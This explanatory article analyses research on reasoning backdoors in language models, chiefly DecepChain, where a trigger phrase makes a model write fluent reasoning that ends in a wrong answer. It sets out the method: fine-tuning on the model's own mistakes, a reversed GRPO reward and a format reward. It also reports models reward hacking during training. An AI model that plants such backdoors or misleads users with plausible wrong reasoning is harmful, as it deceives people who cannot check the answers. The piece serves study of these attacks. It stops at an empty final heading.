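# Backdoors that make a language model reason plausibly to wrong answers

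## What a reasoning backdoor is and who could plant one

A large language model answers a question by generating text piece by piece. On problems in mathematics, science or programming, most current models first write out step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning usually makes the final answer more accurate, and readers can inspect it.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves as its users expect on a clean prompt, which has no trigger, but produces what the attacker wanted when the trigger is present. Backdoors predate today's language models. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that target reasoning, traces them to computer vision, where attackers planted a pattern in some of the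 training images and tied it to a label they chose.

A reasoning backdoor acts on the chain of thought, or on the link between the chain of thought and the answer. The clearest published case is *DecepChain* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *DecepChain* trained open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (small by current standards) to solve mathematics problems normally, but to write fluent reasoning towards a wrong answer when the prompt ended with "What do you think?"

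In one example, the model is asked how many stickers Jasmine has after she receives 15, loses 7, and then receives another 5. The benign response calculates 15 − 7 = 8 and 8 + 5 = 13, and answers 13. The triggered response opens in the same helpful tone and lists the right operations in the right order (start with 15, subtract 7, add 5), but then switches to Python for the calculation and answers 45.

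Anyone who does that sum will notice the error, but the one in a second example is easier to miss. John runs 60 miles a week, for three hours on the first day and half as long on each of two other days, so he runs for six hours at 10 miles per hour. The triggered response contains a short program that sets up this calculation, but it gives the program's output as 5.5 when running the code would produce 10.

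Shen and colleagues argue that such responses are dangerous because users mostly ask a model questions they can't answer themselves, so they have nothing to check the result against. Few go through the reasoning line by line, and they accept or reject the answer based on whether the steps look competent. The argument rests on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, and it fits some uses better than others. A programmer, for example, can at least run the code. But when users do judge an answer by how its reasoning reads, fluent wrong reasoning is worse than garbled reasoning, because the attacker has shaped the text they would use to catch the error.

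### Who could plant one

Whether someone could plant a reasoning backdoor depends on what they can change. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker fully controls post-training, when a developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and adapts it to follow instructions and solve problems.

In post-training, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning to make models reason better. In SFT, the developer supplies example responses and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, the developer scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. One complete response, including the reasoning and the answer, is called a rollout. Mathematics suits a verifiable reward, in which a program compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.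 A plain verifiable reward depends only on the final answer, not on whether the steps are sound. Someone who controls the reward can therefore reverse it on triggered prompts, so that wrong answers receive 1, and leave the rest of the pipeline looking normal.

In the notation of *DecepChain*, the model receives a question $x$ and generates a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $y$. The reward $r(x,c,y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the question contains the trigger $t$, the attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer ($r(x,c,y)=0$) with a chain of thought that looks on the surface like a benign one. Without the trigger, the attacker wants performance to stay unchanged.

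Shen and colleagues acknowledge that full control of post-training is a strong assumption, and they call their setting a worst-case "stress test" of what a model can be made to do. An outsider cannot retrain a model that a company serves only through its own interface. Hu and colleagues count this among the main practical limits on reasoning backdoors, since many published methods need direct access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

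The practical way to plant a reasoning backdoor is to train it into an open model and upload the result for others to download. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), a paper about a backdoor that suppresses reasoning, describes a likely disguise, an "improved" version of a popular model such as DeepSeek-R1. *Unreal Thinking* (2026) covers reasoning backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that users load on top of an existing open model. In both cases the victim chooses to run the attacker's weights, and testing on clean prompts may reveal nothing odd.

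Other papers assume an attacker with less access. In *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change only a fraction of the fine-tuning data and has no control over the model's architecture, the training procedure or the system that later runs the model. The paper's examples are someone who poisons a public dataset and an insider at a firm that fine-tunes models for clients. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker has no access to the model or its training data and instead edits the prompt, either as a hired prompt-writing service or by intercepting the text between the user and the chatbot.

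What an experiment shows about reasoning backdoors depends on how much access it gives the attacker. The DecepChain results are evidence of what a malicious publisher could do with an open model, but not that someone could do the same by slipping a few bad examples into a dataset. In all of this work, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves to study them.

Once the model is in use, an attacker positioned between user and model can add the trigger. But people also type "What do you think?" unprompted, so that trigger could activate the backdoor with no attacker present. This is a risk for the attacker, because a model that goes wrong whenever somebody uses a common phrase will sooner or later attract complaints.

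### What the backdoor changes

In their survey, Hu and colleagues divide reasoning backdoors into three classes by how the manipulation works. In the associative class, training ties the trigger directly to an output, and the model bypasses its reasoning. In the passive class, the model follows a rule that the attacker has embedded. In the active class, the model picks up a flawed pattern from planted examples and generalises it. These classes are reasonable for thinking about mechanisms, but they separate attacks that have the same symptom. Someone examining a model would find it more useful to sort the survey's examples by whether the trigger changes the content of the reasoning, its length, or whether it happens at all.

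DecepChain, BadChain and most other attacks in this literature change the content of the reasoning. The steps contain or lead to an error, and the user gets a wrong answer.

Some backdoors lengthen a model's reasoning without changing its answer. BadThink, by Liu and colleagues, aims to maximise the ratio of reasoning length with the trigger to reasoning length without it, counting only cases where the final answer stays the same. They report reasoning more than 17 times as long on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The extra reasoning uses more computation and delays the answer, but a test that measures only accuracy will miss it. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) built an adjustable version in which the number of trigger repetitions controls how many redundant steps the model adds to a correct solution.

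The third possibility is that the backdoor removes the reasoning. *To Think or Not to Think* presents a backdoor called BoT (short for "Break CoT", where CoT means chain of thought), which makes a reasoning model skip its long deliberation and answer at once. Hu and colleagues describe the resulting answers as often faster and less reliable. This backdoor is easy to notice because a model that normally writes pages of working writes none.

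Two newer attacks fit this scheme less well. *MirageBackdoor* (2026) keeps the chain of thought clean and has the model give a wrong answer after it. None of the three things changes, but the answer no longer follows from the reasoning. This is not sharply different from DecepChain, because in the sticker problem, too, the listed steps are right and 45 does not follow from them. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026), the model moves through hidden stages as its total exposure to triggers grows, and its reasoning changes gradually instead of switching on and off.

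### From planted examples to planted training

The work that led to DecepChain began with attacks on the prompt. A common way to get a chain of thought from a model is to show it a few worked examples, which it imitates. Xiang and colleagues tampered with some of those examples by adding a trigger to the question, inserting an extra step at the end of the reasoning, and changing the answer to match. In the arithmetic tests, the extra step multiplied the correct answer by 2.1. When a new question contained the trigger, the model tended to include the extra step in its own reasoning.

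The attack worked best on GPT-4, the strongest model Xiang and colleagues tried. Averaged over six benchmarks in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning, it succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama2. The baseline attacks never got above 18.3%. Xiang and colleagues attribute the advantage over the baselines to the extra step, which connects the question to the false answer. Without it, the attack has to override coherent reasoning that leads to a different answer. They think a model that reasons better also follows the planted step more faithfully.

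The weakness is that readers can see the bridge. Shen and colleagues print a BadChain response that contains the line "Luminous serendipitous conundrum 2 * 2.1 = 4.2", which looks strange even to a reader who knows no mathematics. They also found that BadChain had little effect on the small models they used. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trigger caused no loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. This agrees with the finding of Xiang and colleagues that stronger reasoners are more susceptible. DecepChain beat BadChain by a large margin, but the comparison is uneven because it is between a retrained model and an edited prompt.

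Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowCoT*, moved the backdoor from the prompt to the weights. They altered about 0.15% of the model's parameters so that a trigger would introduce an error partway through the reasoning and lead the model to a conclusion consistent with that error. They report a 94.4% attack success rate and describe the resulting reasoning as logically coherent. Shen and colleagues doubt that it is coherent. They point to unnatural phrases such as "incorrect calculation" in ShadowCoT's output and expect that human and model judges would trust almost none of it. They could not test this prediction because Zhao and colleagues had released neither the code nor the data needed to reproduce the attack, so nobody has compared the plausibility of the two methods side by side.

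DecepChain takes its wrong reasoning from a model's own mistakes. In BadChain the attacker composes the false step, and Zhao and colleagues assembled a collection of corrupted chains, partly by hand. Shen and colleagues noticed that when a competent model gets a mathematics problem wrong, its reasoning is usually still fluent, well formatted and locally consistent. They collected these natural errors, attached the trigger to the questions and fine-tuned the model on them, mixed with correct responses to clean prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reversed reward. Summaries sometimes omit this second stage (*MirageBackdoor* mentions only the fine-tuning on deceptive traces), but with fine-tuning alone the attack success rate stayed low on most of the datasets.

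### Backdoors, honest mistakes and unfaithful reasoning

Because DecepChain is built from ordinary errors, a single response can't show whether a model has a backdoor. Shen and colleagues include an example that illustrates this, apparently unintentionally. Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, and every second glass costs 60% of that price. The correct total is $64, for eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3. The response they present as benign applies the discount only to the sixteenth glass and gets $78. The triggered response makes the same misreading, then writes 75 + 3 = 78.5. Both answers are wrong, but nobody trained the model to make the first error and no trigger phrase caused it. Evidence for a backdoor has to come from comparing the model's responses with and without the trigger over many questions.

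Unfaithful reasoning is a different problem. A chain of thought is unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. This can happen without an attacker, and the answer may be correct. Shen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a chain of thought can misrepresent how the model reaches a conclusion, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models often leave out the factors behind their answers.

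A backdoored response can also be unfaithful. In the running problem, the trigger causes the 5.5, but the reasoning never mentions the trigger. It is harder to tell whether the written steps help produce the answer, and the examples differ. In one problem, four people share 8, 10, 1 and 5 paintball guns equally. The triggered response adds 8, 10 and 1, leaves out the 5, and stops at 19 without dividing by four. The answer follows from the faulty steps there, while in the sticker problem it doesn't. Shen and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the reasoning produces the wrong answer or the model produces the reasoning to fit it, because they examined only inputs and outputs, not the computation in between. They call all of this "deceptive", but acknowledge that the term has no agreed definition or measure. It describes the effect on a reader, and the experiments do not show that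 the model intends anything.

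## How a reversed reward teaches wrong answers

The training behind DecepChain has three stages. Shen and colleagues sort the model's own rollouts into correct and wrong ones, fine-tune the model on a mixture of the two, and then run reinforcement learning with the reward reversed on triggered prompts. (The main text of their paper counts the sorting and the fine-tuning as one stage, while the appendix counts them separately.)

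### Sorting the model's own rollouts

The rollouts come from the roughly 7,470 training questions of GSM8K, with four per question. A filter removes wrong rollouts with obvious defects, such as repeated sentences, and the remaining wrong ones go into a set $\mathcal{D}_w$. An equal number of correct rollouts go into a set $\mathcal{D}_c$.

Shen and colleagues then add the trigger $t$ to every question in $\mathcal{D}_w$ and leave the responses unchanged. Each entry $(x+t, c, y)$ in the new set $\mathcal{D}'_w$ contains a question with "What do you think?" appended, a chain of thought, and a wrong answer. The model generated that chain of thought in reply to the question without the trigger, so the trigger is connected to the mistake only because the attacker paired them.

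Shen and colleagues ran one pass of ordinary reinforcement learning on three of the models, including both sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, before collecting any rollouts. The mistakes in those models' rollouts therefore come from a fairly competent solver, which matters because the attack depends on errors that look like good work.

The resulting dataset is small, with 210 examples for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, half of them wrong and half correct. A model that solves about 85% of such problems would make thousands of mistakes in four attempts at each problem in the training set, so either the filter removed most of the errors or the rollouts covered only part of the set.

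### Fine-tuning on the mixture

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce a number called the loss. In DecepChain the loss is the standard one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta([c,y]\mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \mathcal{D}'_w \cup \mathcal{D}_c$$

Here $\pi_\theta([c,y]\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, responds to the question $x$ with exactly the chain of thought $c$ and answer $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches 0. The minus sign therefore makes the loss large when the model assigns low probability to the example responses. Training reduces the loss by making those responses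 more likely.

A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one given 0.1 adds about 2.3. The sum covers every token, including the polite opening, the restatement of the problem, the formatting of the answer and the few tokens where the arithmetic goes wrong.

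This formula doesn't measure correctness. The model is trained to reproduce wrong solutions to triggered questions in the same way as correct solutions to clean ones. It can learn to make mistakes in response to the trigger only from the pattern in the data, where the phrase always accompanies a wrong solution. Shen and colleagues train the model for 20 passes over the dataset.

### Reversing the reward

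On a clean prompt, Shen and colleagues keep the usual verifiable reward. Write $y^*$ for the known correct answer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The reward is then

$$r_{\mathrm{acc}}(x,c,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y = y^*\,] \qquad \text{if } t \notin x$$

On a triggered prompt they swap the two values:

$$r_{\mathrm{acc}}(x,c,y) = \mathbb{1}[\,y \neq y^*\,] \qquad \text{if } t \in x$$

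Any wrong answer earns the full reward. In the sticker problem, where the correct answer is 13, the model would earn 1 for either 45 or 14. The model can therefore reach a wrong answer in whatever way is easiest for it on each question, whereas fine-tuning trained it on one particular wrong solution per question. The attacker needs only the answer key that honest training would use, since both cases compare $y$ with the known answer.

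Neither case depends on the chain of thought, so a triggered rollout with careful steps and one small mistake gets the same reward as nonsense that ends in a wrong number. For triggered prompts, Shen and colleagues therefore add a format reward that checks simple rules about the form of the response.

In the main experiments half of the training prompts contain the trigger, and a little arithmetic shows what this does. Suppose a model ignores the trigger and answers a fraction $p$ of all questions correctly. It earns $p$ on average on clean prompts and $1-p$ on triggered ones, so its overall average is

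$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. Getting better at mathematics across the board earns such a model nothing, and neither does getting worse. The only way to earn more than one half is to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, and a model that is always right on clean prompts and always wrong on triggered ones earns 1. The reward thus favours the conditional behaviour that the attacker wants, without any example of what that behaviour looks like.

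### How GRPO uses the reward

A reward is only a score, and the training method has to convert it into changes to the weights. DecepChain uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The method then computes a quantity called the advantage for each of them:

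$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A rollout's advantage is its reward minus its group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Apart from some averaging over rollouts and tokens, the quantity that GRPO tries to increase for each rollout $o_i$ to a question $q$ is

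$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is how much more likely the rollout has become since the model wrote it. If the advantage $A_i$ is positive, raising $\rho_i$ increases the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. Clipping stops any further gain, which limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. The reward enters the objective only through $A_i$, so reversing it for the backdoor leaves the rest of the objective unchanged.

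Take a group of eight rollouts, six with the correct answer and two with a wrong one. On a clean prompt the rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75. For a group of $N$ rewards of which $k$ are 1 and the rest 0, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k}{N}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)}$$

which here is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.433$. Each correct rollout has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433 \approx +0.58$, and each wrong one has $(0-0.75)/0.433 \approx -1.73$. Training reinforces the correct solutions and suppresses the mistakes.

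If the prompt contains the trigger and the model writes the same eight rollouts, the six correct ones get a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones get 1. The mean reward is then 0.25, and the standard deviation is still 0.433. Each correct rollout now has an advantage of $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$, and each wrong one has $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$.

The numbers are the same with the signs swapped, and this holds for any group. Replacing every reward $r_i$ with $1-r_i$ turns the mean $\mu$ into $1-\mu$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so the new advantage is

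$$A'_i = \frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\mu)}{\sigma} = -A_i$$

The format reward doesn't change this result if every rollout in the group passes the format check. It then shrinks all the accuracy rewards by the same factor and adds the same constant to each, and both changes cancel in the formula.

On a triggered prompt, the advantages for different splits of the eight rollouts are as follows.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
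|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |
| 7 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 6 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 4 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |

The rarer outcome has the larger advantage in magnitude. At the start of training, a competent model still solves most triggered problems, so training strongly reinforces its occasional wrong answers. Later, when most triggered rollouts are wrong, training penalizes the remaining correct ones just as strongly.

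*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reduces a group's combined update to the product $\sigma \Delta s$. The factor $\Delta s$ compares the direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely with the direction that makes the wrong ones more likely. The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.43 when six are, and 0.33 when seven are. Other things being equal, a prompt therefore has the most influence when the model gets it right about half the time. A group can have a small effect even when one of its rollouts has a large advantage.

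### When all the rollouts agree

If all eight rollouts are correct, they all receive the same reward, which is 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a triggered prompt. Each reward then equals the mean and $\sigma$ is zero, so the advantage formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the standard convention of setting the advantage to 0, so that the rewards in that group have no effect on the weights.

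*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows this in practice with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the smaller of the two Qwen2.5-Math models that Shen and colleagues attacked. The paper reports GRPO training on 190 competition problems from the MATH collection, selected because the model's 512 rollouts on each were either all correct or all wrong. The advantage signal vanished, leaving mostly the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

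When every rollout in a group answers a triggered prompt correctly, the attack has failed completely on that prompt, but GRPO does nothing to correct it because every rollout earns the same reward of 0. The reversed reward can only amplify mistakes that already appear in the rollouts. All-correct groups are more common on problems the model rarely gets wrong. Eight independent rollouts are all correct 27% of the time if the model's error rate on a problem is 15%, and 92% of the time if it is 1%. At the 1% error rate, most of the triggered prompts built on that problem are wasted.

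A triggered group in which every answer is wrong also has no effect, even though they all earn full marks. *EP-GRPO* (2026) notes that uniform groups are common on very hard problems, where a model fails every time, and on problems it has mastered. On a very hard problem, the model may earn the reward for a failure that the trigger did not cause.

### Why fine-tuning alone fails

Shen and colleagues tested a model that had gone through the sorting and fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning. The version of their paper presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists this model as "BadNet". The following table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent. The figures with the trigger are 100 minus the published attack success rate, which counts any wrong answer as a success.

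| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only, clean | Fine-tuning only, with trigger | Full training, clean | Full training, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 85.83 | 86.37 | 89.31 | 0.00 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 69.20 | 67.92 | 77.04 | 1.16 |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 26.54 | 25.81 | 28.52 | 2.43 |
| AMC23 (school competition, 40 problems) | 46.00 | 51.00 | 51.50 | 1.50 |
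| AIME24 (harder competition, 30 problems) | 6.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0.00 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 29.69 | 29.39 | 36.52 | 1.22 |

After fine-tuning alone, the trigger made almost no difference. It lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.28 percentage points, which gives a relative attack score (RAS, the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys) of 1.85%. On AMC23 and AIME24, the model solved about two more problems with the trigger than without it. After reinforcement learning, the RAS on MATH-500 was 98.49%.

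The GSM8K row is the most informative. The fine-tuning examples came from GSM8K's own training questions, so the test questions are as close to them as new questions can be, yet the model did no worse with the trigger than without it. Shen and colleagues write that the fine-tuned model already shows the backdoor "to some extent", but their GSM8K figures show no sign of it for either size of Qwen2.5-Math. Difficulty in carrying the behaviour over to unfamiliar problems therefore can't be the only reason fine-tuning failed.

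They hypothesize that fine-tuning mainly teaches "fixed response patterns", while the attack needs a more abstract association between the trigger and being wrong. Each of the 105 wrong solutions contains a different mistake, specific to its question, so a model can learn to reproduce them without learning how to fail on a new question. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts thousands of questions itself, and the only thing the rewarded attempts on triggered prompts reliably share is a wrong answer.

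This is plausible because most tokens in a fluent wrong solution would also fit in a correct one, so much of the SFT loss comes from text unrelated to the mistake. But the flipped reward depends only on whether the answer is wrong.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because the two kinds of training also differed greatly in scale. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model meant 20 passes over 210 examples, or 4,200 in total counting repeats. Reinforcement learning meant ten passes over about 7,470 questions and one pass over another 12,000, with a group of rollouts for each question on every pass. Perhaps fine-tuning failed because 105 wrong solutions are too few. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on many thousands of its own mistakes and see whether the RAS stays near zero. Poisoned fine-tuning data is enough to plant some other backdoors, such as BadThink, which makes a model's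 reasoning many times longer.

Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ReShift*, also combined fine-tuning with GRPO, in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They fine-tuned until the trigger produced a preset target answer more than 80% of the time on validation questions. They then used GRPO to train the later part of each response, rewarding that target answer rather than any wrong answer. Fine-tuning clearly achieved more there than in DecepChain. This fits the hypothesis, because a preset answer is a fixed pattern, but it fits the explanation from scale equally well, because Dou and colleagues used about 6,600 training examples.

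Fine-tuning produces no measurable failure on GSM8K, and its main effect in DecepChain seems to be on the quality of the responses. Shen and colleagues describe it as a starting point that stabilises the model's exploration during reinforcement learning. When they skipped it, the model still learned to fail on triggered prompts, apparently because it already made enough mistakes on GSM8K for the flipped reward to reinforce, but its responses collapsed into meaningless text.

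### From easy problems to hard ones

Shen and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning on GSM8K for ten passes, then on MATH for one. They held out 500 of MATH's 12,500 problems, the MATH-500 set, for testing. Both stages used the usual reward on clean prompts and the flipped reward on triggered prompts.

The attack trains on easier questions before harder ones because training directly on harder questions led to a low attack success rate, while training only on easier ones produced a backdoor that carried over poorly to harder problems. In the published results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training only on the easier questions, from GSM8K, gave an RAS of 97.95% on GSM8K but 51.67% on MATH-500 and 58.54% on AMC23. Adding the MATH training raised these to 99.03%, 85.52% and 87.95%.

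The trigger cut the GSM8K-only model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.36% to 33.04%. That drop is too small for an attacker who wants reliable failure, but it is large for a model that had received no flipped reward on any MATH problem. The model had evidently learned something about the trigger that was not tied to grade-school word problems, which gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning teaches a general association. After the MATH training, the trigger cut accuracy from 72.36% to 10.48%.

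Some of the improvement on MATH-500 must come from familiarity, because the added training problems belong to the same collection as the test problems. AMC23 is better evidence that the backdoor itself became more general, because neither training set used problems from it. But AMC23 has only 40 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

These figures show that the harder problems help, but not that the order matters, because the comparison run left out the MATH problems. The evidence on order is Shen and colleagues' remark that starting with harder questions works badly, for which they give no numbers. Training on MATH before GSM8K, or on both mixed together, with the same total number of rollouts, would show whether the order matters.

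Their explanation for the order is again a hypothesis. Mistakes on easy problems tend to have simple causes, such as a slip in a calculation, so the model can more easily learn to connect the trigger with making them. It can then extend this connection to problems where mistakes are more complicated.

Another possible reason is that a model has less to gain from learning what the trigger means on questions it already often gets wrong. A model that ignores the trigger and solves 85% of the questions earns an average reward of only 0.15 on triggered prompts. If it solves only a third, it already earns about 0.67, and many of its groups will contain only wrong answers and have no effect on training. This would be a serious problem when starting with olympiad problems, but less of one with MATH, because the 1.5B model solves about 73% of MATH-500 after ordinary GRPO and would earn only about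 0.27 on triggered prompts by ignoring the trigger. Most MATH problems are not hard enough for ordinary failures to hide the signal, so the reported difficulty of starting with harder questions probably needs some further explanation, such as the one Shen and colleagues propose.

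## What keeps the wrong reasoning fluent

The wrong reasoning in DecepChain is fluent because the model is fine-tuned on its own well-formed mistakes and because Shen and colleagues add a format reward on triggered prompts. The flipped reward depends only on the final answer, so it cannot explain why the text before that answer reads well.

### Mistakes that already read well

The wrong rollouts that Shen and colleagues collected for fine-tuning were already fluent, and the fully trained models make mistakes of the same kind. In one published example, $\omega$ is a complex number other than 1 with $\omega^{1997}=1$, and the model has to add up $1/(1+\omega^k)$ for every $k$ from 1 to 1997. The triggered response pairs the term for $k$ with the term for $1997-k$, correctly shows that each pair adds up to 1, and correctly counts 998 pairs. The term left over is the last one, $k=1997$, which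 equals 1/2, so the sum is 998.5. The response instead treats the "middle" term, $k=999$, as the leftover and gives $998 + 1/(1+\omega^{999})$ as its answer. A reader has to work out which terms are in the pairs to see the mistake.

In another example, which needs less mathematics, the task is to find the smallest $x$ at which $\sqrt{(x-3)^2-(x-8)^2}$ is defined. The correct answer is 5.5. The triggered response describes the right method, but then contains a short program that miscopies the 3 as a 4. It reports the program's output as 24/5, although the miscopied program would give 6.

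Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce fluent but wrong reasoning after the trigger. To build the training data, Shen and colleagues kept only wrong rollouts that passed the same rules they later used for the format reward. The fine-tuned model still answers most triggered GSM8K questions correctly, but by the time reinforcement learning starts, it has already been trained on well-formatted wrong solutions.

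### How a flipped reward invites nonsense

An ordinary verifiable reward indirectly encourages a model to write coherently, because a response full of random words almost never ends in the correct answer and so earns nothing. The flipped reward removes that pressure, because random words almost always earn 1. They even earn it more reliably than careful reasoning, which tends to lead a capable model to the right answer on an easy problem.

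Shen and colleagues frequently saw the model exploit the program that computed the reward. Sometimes the model gave a correct answer followed by a wrong one. The program checked only the last answer and returned a reward of 1, but the response was useless to the attacker because a reader would see the correct answer and notice the contradiction.

This is a case of reward hacking, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as a model raising its training reward while the true objective falls. The true objective here is the attacker's goal of a wrong answer that people will believe, but the reward measures only whether the answer is wrong. In an experiment without a backdoor, the same paper also found that a reward that checks only outcomes did no better than chance at ranking faithful explanations above unfaithful ones.

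The model can also stop writing solutions. Shen and colleagues show two collapsed responses to a simple inequality. One copies the instruction to reason step by step, then repeats the question and its trigger over and over. The other mixes fragments of several languages with program code, followed by an unrelated exchange about a theory of belief. Both would earn the full flipped reward because neither solves the inequality.

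A format rule in a training pipeline is not a sign of a backdoor, because developers face similar problems in honest training and use similar remedies. In *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its output, which led the language model judging it to approve failed attempts. The researchers stopped this by adding a style check. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds penalties for badly structured responses in medical question answering.

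### The format reward

The remedy in DecepChain is a short program, written $V$, that returns true or false for each response. It makes three main checks:

- The response must give one final answer. In the models' usual format the final answer stands in a box, and for the Qwen2.5-Math models a response fails if it has no box or more than one.
- No sentence may appear more than five times.
- The response must not contain stray text from the prompt, such as the instruction to reason step by step or the label for the assistant's turn.

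Two smaller rules reject responses that leave the box empty or give the answer in the first sentence. The second rule at least makes the model write something before it answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which thinks at length before writing a final response, needed a slightly different checker. The checker for the other models rejects any response with a question mark, presumably because a question mark usually means that the model is repeating the prompt. The DeepSeek checker drops that rule because reasoning models constantly write questions while thinking. It also allows one boxed answer in the thinking and another in the final response. The published rules do not require the two to match, so a response with a correct answer in the thinking and a wrong one at the end would pass. In the printed examples, the two answers match.

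None of the rules tests whether a step is valid. The response about $\omega$ passes, and so would a response claiming that 2 + 2 = 5, as long as it put its answer in one box and didn't repeat itself. The first version of the paper called this component a "plausibility regularizer", which suggests that it measures how convincing the reasoning is. Shen and colleagues use a more accurate name, "rule-based format reward", in the version presented at ICML 2026.

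On a triggered prompt, the model's reward combines the two parts:

$$r(x,c,y) = \alpha\, r_{\mathrm{acc}}(x,c,y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[\,V(c,y)=\text{true}\,] \qquad \text{if } t \in x$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the flipped accuracy reward and $\alpha$ is its weight, which Shen and colleagues set to 0.8. Clean prompts keep the ordinary accuracy reward with no format term. A triggered response can earn one of four amounts.

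| Response to a triggered prompt | Accuracy part | Format part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, passes the checks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, fails the checks | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct answer, passes the checks | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct answer, fails the checks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The response with two answers now gets a reward of 0.8 instead of 1. This small penalty can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards.

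Suppose four rollouts to a triggered prompt all have wrong answers, and one is garbled. The three fluent rollouts each get a reward of 1 and the garbled one gets 0.8, so the mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.087. Each fluent rollout has an advantage of $(1-0.95)/0.087 \approx +0.58$, and the garbled one has $(0.8-0.95)/0.087 \approx -1.73$, so training makes the garbled response much less likely.

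Without the format term, all four rollouts would earn 1, so their advantages would all be 0 and nothing would discourage the garbling. The format term matters most late in training, when nearly every triggered answer is wrong and the accuracy term usually gives every rollout the same score.

The result for this group does not depend on the exact weight. The group's rewards take only two values, 1 and $\alpha$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. A weight of 0.6 or 0.99 would give the same +0.58 and −1.73, and only a weight of exactly 1 would remove the effect.

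Training strongly reinforces a garbled wrong answer, despite the format term, when every other response in the group is correct. If three rollouts are fluent and correct and the fourth is garbled and wrong, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives the garbled rollout an advantage of +1.73. If the group instead has one fluent mistake, one garbled response and two correct answers, the fluent mistake gets the largest advantage, about +1.26, compared with +0.70 for the garbled response and −0.98 for each correct answer. The format reward can only favour fluent mistakes when the model is already producing some.

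### Removing one part at a time

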